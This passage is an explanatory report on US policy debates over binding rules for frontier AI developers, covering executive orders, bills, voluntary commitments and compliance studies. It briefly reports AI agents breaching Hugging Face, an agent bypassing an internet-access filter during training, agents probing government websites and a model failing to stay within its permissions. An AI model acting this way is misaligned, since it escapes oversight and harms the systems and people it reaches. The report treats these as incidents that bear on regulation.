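# Binding external rules for frontier AI developers in the United States: the competing positions

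## What is the dispute about, and how did it begin?

The United States has no federal statute on how companies develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, two presidents, members of both parties in Congress, state legislators and the companies have argued over whether it should have one. Supporters of a light-touch approach want to rely on voluntary commitments, existing law and a minimal national standard. Others want binding external rules, meaning legal duties that someone other than the company enforces and that carry a penalty for breach. These rules could range from a requirement to publish a safety plan to a prohibition.

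For most of that time the dispute was confined to specialists, but it has since spread beyond them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, cites an exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the figure combines two subjects, it may include voters who are angry about a data centre's effect on the local power bill but have no opinion about model safety.

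### Whom the rules would cover

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general AI models. Because "most capable" is too imprecise for a law, lawmakers usually define these models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Lawmakers commonly set the threshold at 10^26 of these operations.

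The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department worked out better technical conditions. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. The order also covered any single data centre whose linked machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a site of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

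Legislators continued to use the threshold of 10^26 operations after the executive order was revoked. A 2026 Utah bill applied to developers that train models using more than that amount of computation and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Developers above a revenue threshold like this are called large frontier developers.

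The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The 2023 order defined its target by capability, as a broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Before training a model, a company can estimate how much computing it will use, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

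### Two tests for any proposal

A rule is binding if the law penalizes a company for breaking it, and external if someone outside the company decides whether the company has complied.

Rules can be external without being binding. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report of 4 December. A company could therefore dismiss its outside auditor and leave the accord without breaking any law. Conversely, a statute that required every developer to write a safety plan but let each developer judge whether it had followed the plan would be binding but not external.

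The legal form also affects whether companies are bound and for how long. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over his veto by two-thirds majorities in both chambers. It lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can place duties on private companies only through powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives him, and a later president can revoke it without Congress. A company that enters a voluntary agreement can ordinarily withdraw without legal penalty.

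States also pass statutes, so federal action raises the question of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal ceiling bars states from going further than the federal rule, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state rules.

### The range of positions

The proposals fall roughly along a line, according to how much each takes out of the company's hands.

Voluntary promises are at one end of the range. They include the September accord and the agreements under which some developers let the government test their models. Disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53, come next. They require a developer to publish its safety framework, meaning its written plan for identifying and managing severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the government within a set time.

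Auditing adds a check on whether a company's published plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute advocates audits for all frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have the government license private auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations.

Unlike the measures described so far, emergency orders could stop a developer from training or releasing a model even if it had filed the required documents and passed its audits. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two lead sponsors. The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, although a provisional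 order would require only a preliminary determination. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power.

Under licensing, a company must wait for an official's approval before it proceeds, whereas an emergency power lets it proceed until an official stops it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that comes close to licensing for one class of system. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement, until federal guardrails are in place.

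Supporters of the strictest rules want a ban or a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligence, which the bill defines by a list of abilities that includes accelerating AI research and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to guard against the risks. The campaign group Irreplaceable goes further and wants to pause all frontier development, which its director says would give Congress time to write good legislation.

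One bill can combine several of these positions, as the FRONTIER Act does with disclosure, audits and emergency orders. The positions also don't divide neatly by party. Republicans co-wrote both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. A Republican also wrote the Utah bill, and the Republican White House wrote to the leader of the state's Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

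### From 2023 to the midterms

The first federal duty on frontier developers came with Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950 that lets the president direct industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to require three kinds of information from companies developing the models he had in view:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them;
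- who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and how securely;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, describes this as a requirement to conduct safety tests and share the results before release. The reporting section published by the Executive Office of the President is narrower. It required companies to report but gave Commerce no power to block a model's release.

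Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, ending the duty after less than fifteen months. His administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". On 23 January he signed a new order directing officials to draw up an AI action plan, which the White House published that July.

Attention shifted to the states. Republicans in Congress had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California enacted SB 53 that September.

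After failing to get a moratorium from Congress, the administration tried using its own powers. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the three is a statute.

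In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Mythos, a model able to find thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. According to Council on Foreign Relations analysts cited by PPC Land, concern about Mythos was one of the reasons for Trump's next order, which he signed on 2 June. The order created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft had proposed 90 days, and the White House shelved it after industry objected. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities rather than the number of operations used to train them. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

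On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Two days later, members of Congress introduced two of the main House bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the history of the first. The second grew from a broader draft that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had circulated in June. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists four more sponsors, two from each party.

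In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Trump and the chief executives reached their accord later that month, and the country voted on 3 November.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans took 173, with three races undecided, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Democrats will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

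From that day Democrats choose which bills reach the floor and which investigations begin. Enacting a law is harder, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) explains. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Trump can veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, about 30 more than Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he has since said he might work with Democrats on healthcare.

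The Democrats have not settled on a bill. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws, but as of 1 December Obernolte had not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Three days later, WPXI found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation or on whether federal rules should preempt state rules. For now, most binding AI rules are state laws, and their subjects vary widely. SB 53 covers frontier developers, while Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a lighter one based on notices.

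The outgoing Congress is still sitting in its lame-duck session, and since 1 December it has acted on AI but not on how companies develop models. On 3 December Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. According to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, its main AI provision requires new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that, on the same day, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Those bills would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and would require a way of tracking chips sent abroad. The defence bill had not yet passed.

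Members of both parties were also trying to pass further AI legislation before January. Obernolte told reporters in November that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer while they still had a majority. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) says the bill would write CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, into law and fund it at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted to pass his AI Kill Switch Act in the same weeks, but it was still in committee in late November. Both bills were competing with the federal budget for Congress's time, since government funding runs out after 11 December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

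## What have frontier developers promised voluntarily, and have they kept to it?

Without a statute, the federal government has relied on what developers agree to do. Since 2023, developers have made four kinds of arrangement with the government, none of them legally binding. The arrangements differ in how much anyone outside the company can check.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to:

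- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity;
- share information about managing risks with other companies, governments, civil society and academics;
- protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to show users that AI produced a piece of content;
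- publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
- give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Elon Musk's xAI was not among them. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so it did not cover a new model that only matched the best available. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best.

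Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. A company that ignored a commitment faced no penalty. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and they outlasted Biden's executive order.

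### Testing by CAISI

In the second arrangement, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. The memoranda allow government staff to assess the risks of the companies' models by using them directly.

According to *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), a briefing from the accounting and consulting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that were testing with CAISI by June.

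A government office, CAISI, does the checking, so this arrangement is more external than the 2023 commitments were. But CAISI can't make a company act on what it finds. EY judges that mandatory review before release would probably need legislation, except where the government sets terms as a customer. A developer that stopped handing over its models would lose some goodwill in Washington, and perhaps some government business, but would not be fined.

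### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added another route to early access, for models with strong hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days and help the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

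The 30 days run before a model's release to the trusted partners, not before its public release as The Next Web describes. The partners may get the model well before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still be within the order's terms. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to a 90-day draft, said the shorter period lets companies take part "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. A review that doesn't delay release gives agencies some time to patch their own systems but much less time to persuade a developer to change a dangerous model.

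The review also omits some risks that Biden's order covered. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests for cyber capabilities, so the review does not cover help with biological weapons or a model's tendency to evade human control.

A developer can decline to take part without penalty, but it cannot refuse the NSA's classification. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a group critical of the order, complained that developers can neither see nor contest the test behind it. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Opponents also worry, according to EY, that a company that declines to take part may suffer for it in other ways. The largest developers raised no such objections in public. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step.

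The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework for this. According to a blog post by Goryachev, it was completed in early August and four companies reviewed it. The White House did not publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The signers ranged from Public Citizen, on the left, to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might withhold some details for security reasons, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards and how the process works (ARI, 2026). They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could give those companies an advantage over smaller and open-source rivals.

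Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether voluntary arrangements work, because people who do not know what a developer agreed to do under the framework cannot tell whether it has done it.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its name follows an order of the same day, which told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

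1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team tests whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

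The accord's audits go further than the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing of models but no outside check on a company's own safety controls. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord does not provide for a government-appointed one. An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. The accord also does not specify a single method of testing and leaves the companies to work out common standards among themselves, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

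The consequences of breaching the accord are vague. Before the text came out, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, while Trump said "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summarized the White House's terms as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

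The accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force on AI met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed some with them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker promise about the board's independent committee, which they "will aim to have" meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

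*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that missing a date carries no penalty. Semafor's report of the meeting, quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems fair, because the public can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. None of the dates has arrived yet, so it is too early to judge whether the companies have kept to the accord.

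According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability".

### How the companies did on the 2023 commitments

Of the four arrangements, only the 2023 commitments are old enough and public enough for a systematic study. Wang and colleagues first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

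They then searched each company's own published documents up to 31 December 2024, with some help from an automated search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and nothing if the documents fell short or the search found none. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

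The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers that a frontier law would mainly cover, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

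The companies did best on promises that required little of them. All sixteen published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with the government, through their memoranda, and only those two had tested for every kind of risk the commitment named.

Eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for that commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. None of the other five companies met all three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 20.8%, and only the lower figure can be right.

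A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since that would help an attacker. Some of the eleven companies develop few models of their own and had little to protect.

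Other scores are probably too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but many earned those points only because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues considered the commitment too vague for a stricter test, so they credited any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct worked against the commitment's aim.

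The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company that already planned to test its models would have scored just as well without signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business already matched the promises better.

### The AI Safety Index

A second, more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on how responsibly they manage the risks of their models, whether or not they have promised anything. Seven experts in AI and its governance reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, including research papers and benchmark results, and from a voluntary survey of the companies. Each reviewer weighted the indicators as they saw fit and gave each company a letter grade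 in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

The grades for the five American companies were as follows.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
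| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

Companies score lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping far more capable systems under control. The Future of Life Institute writes in its summary that no company exceeds a C- in this area, but the best grade in its table is a D+. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI's overall grade has fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's has risen from D to D+.

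The institute that gave the grades has a position in this debate. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and one of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. Its ranking of the companies is still close to the one Wang and colleagues found with a different method. OpenAI and Anthropic swap the top two places, and Google and Meta follow in both rankings.

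The index, too, depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than any other area, and a developer that publishes a detailed safety framework gives reviewers something to credit. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and in the same month it came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident does not prove the grade wrong, especially since a C+ is not a high mark, but it shows that a company can test its models more broadly than its rivals do and still lose control of one.

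Disclosure has some value in itself, since outsiders cannot challenge a safety plan they have never seen. But neither study measures how often models cause harm, or whether a company would withhold a dangerous model if doing so were expensive.

### Pledges to pause, and actual pauses

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

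The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. The reviewers accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves. Axios took the finding as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had created a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

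Anthropic withdrew its pledge openly rather than breaking it in secret, and its reason has some merit. A company that stops alone gives up revenue and influence while the others carry on. If it is the more careful company, its pause leaves less careful ones ahead. But a pledge that lapses whenever a rival is near will seldom apply in a close race. The episode shows that a developer can rewrite a voluntary promise when competition makes it hard to keep, and that nobody outside the company can hold it to the old version.

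OpenAI's conduct later in the year is evidence on the other side. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) of its latest models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the two-week pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September.

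A second pause came later that month, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed government websites.

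On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

No law required OpenAI to take any of these steps. It took them in a competitive market, only months after the index's reviewers had counted it among the companies that weakened their pledges to pause. A company's pledges therefore seem a poor guide to what it will do, since it may do more or less than it promised. The shelved release is the most impressive case because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the product reached the public, whereas the training pauses followed incidents.

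OpenAI still decided what to pause, for how long, and when to start again. It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and no outsider has the authority to decide whether that confidence is justified. The Future of Life Institute had already urged the company to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. If those leaders had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, no federal official could have cited the September accord to stop them.

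The public also hears mainly about restraint that companies disclose or journalists uncover. If another developer ran similar tests, got similar results and released its model anyway, the public might not find out until something went wrong. One company's caution also doesn't bind the others. At xAI, which ranked lowest of the American companies in the index, the reviewers found no procedure linking the decision to release a model to whether it had crossed a danger threshold.

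## What is the case for a light-touch federal approach?

Binding external rules have drawbacks too, so the companies' uneven record on voluntary promises does not prove that such rules would do better. Supporters of a light-touch approach mainly argue that new duties on frontier developers would help China, raise costs, write early mistakes into law, duplicate existing law, protect the largest companies and give the government a power it might abuse. Several of these arguments are much stronger against a licence or a pause than against a duty to publish a safety plan, which helps explain why the people who make them favour different policies.

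### No new duties, or only narrow ones

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who has advised Trump on AI, wants very little federal regulation. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he puts the responsibility for safety on developers and says of public alarm about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." He argued the same month that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

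The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a similar position. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary, counts more than 100 directives, which instruct federal agencies rather than developers. The White House science office was to ask which federal regulations hinder AI. The Federal Trade Commission was to review investigations begun under Biden, and budget officials were to consider a state's AI rules when making funding decisions. The plan also addressed frontier risks by directing CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security dangers in partnership with their developers, and the Defense Department to start a research programme on controlling AI systems.

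Other advocates of a light-touch approach would accept more federal regulation. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter, asks Congress to preempt certain state laws for a limited period while it develops a lasting national framework. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, the policy analyst Will Rinehart recommended narrow preemption along with pilot programmes and sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. Fox News' opinion piece *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026) calls for one federal standard for the most powerful systems, with government testing before wide deployment. Representative Obernolte went further by co-writing the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and emergency orders.

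Sacks wants Congress to pass "one rulebook", but that phrase can describe a law with almost no requirements or one that imposes substantial duties.

### Would rules help China?

Sacks made the best-known version of this argument in June 2026, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He said the United States could lose the race if it created "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said. "So really, every month counts." The argument holds only if China is close behind, the proposed rules would use up a meaningful part of the lead, and losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules might prevent.

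On the first point, most estimates of the gap in months are close to his. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. The gap may have widened this autumn. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at three to six months in September and perhaps nine by late November.

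The race looks almost level on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's annual AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who in October found a gap of 3% on LiveBench, a general test of AI models, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

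These figures can be compatible with a gap of several months, because when the leading models all do well on a test, a small difference in score can hide a large difference on harder work. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in a comparison of front-end coding, which led to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the model's release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When asked to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, the most capable American models gained full control of the target software in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers call these results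 preliminary, and they cover only hacking, but that was the skill that worried Washington most in 2026.

So the American lead is real and fairly short. Whether the proposed rules would use it up depends on which rules they are.

A disclosure law does not make a company wait for anyone's approval. Staff can write a safety framework while the model is training, and the company can release the model on schedule. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced at a constant rate since September 2024, by 14 points a year on its index. If SB 53 had badly slowed the leading developers, most of which it covers, that rate should have started to fall this year. This is a weak test, since the law is mild and recent, and faster progress elsewhere could mask a small delay. But anyone who claims that disclosure is making the United States lose the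 AI race should be able to name a release it delayed.

A compulsory review before release would reduce the lead more. The draft of Trump's June order allowed 90 days, which is between a third and a half of a lead of six to nine months. But the lead would shrink by those three months only once if developers kept training their next models during each review. Every release would come three months late, but the releases would be no further apart than before.

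A pause in training is different, because Chinese developers would gain on American ones for as long as it lasted. Sacks's argument is strong here, and people who want to slow down accept it. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a slower pace but writes that it "will be limited by the lead that US companies have".

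Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the best reply to the China argument. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, the argument rules out regulation whether the lead is four months or 14. Qian also thinks many signs of Chinese strength are misleading. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. This point is stronger for a short slowdown than for a long one, which would give Chinese chipmakers time to improve.

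The role of chips is also a reason to doubt that regulation explains China's progress. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the cause. The timing supports him, since Chinese models gained ground on LiveBench in 2026, while the United States had no federal statute on frontier models. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI. Ahmed links China's more recent difficulties to export controls and to a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Selling China more advanced chips would probably shrink the American lead more than asking six American companies to file safety plans.

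Some duties might even protect the American lead. If a foreign government stole an American model's weights, the United States would immediately lose its advantage in that model. Few companies could show that they had kept their 2023 promise to protect weights, so a rule requiring them to do so would improve safety and help the United States compete with China.

### What would compliance cost?

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that a "patchwork" of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The argument is that lawyers, paperwork and delays cost money, so companies build fewer products and customers adopt them more slowly. This reduces economic output, and the rules may not prevent enough harm to make up for the loss.

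The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has tried to put a number on this. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Cheaper federal contracts account for $39 billion. The other $561 billion, some 94% of the total, is extra tax revenue, which Wagener calculates as follows:

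1. He takes a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035.
2. He applies it to a forecast of GDP from the Congressional Budget Office. This gives an extra $659 billion of output in 2035 and smaller amounts in the years before.
3. He assumes that the government will collect 17.3% of the extra output in tax, its historical average share of GDP. That comes to $114 billion in 2035 and $561 billion over the ten years.

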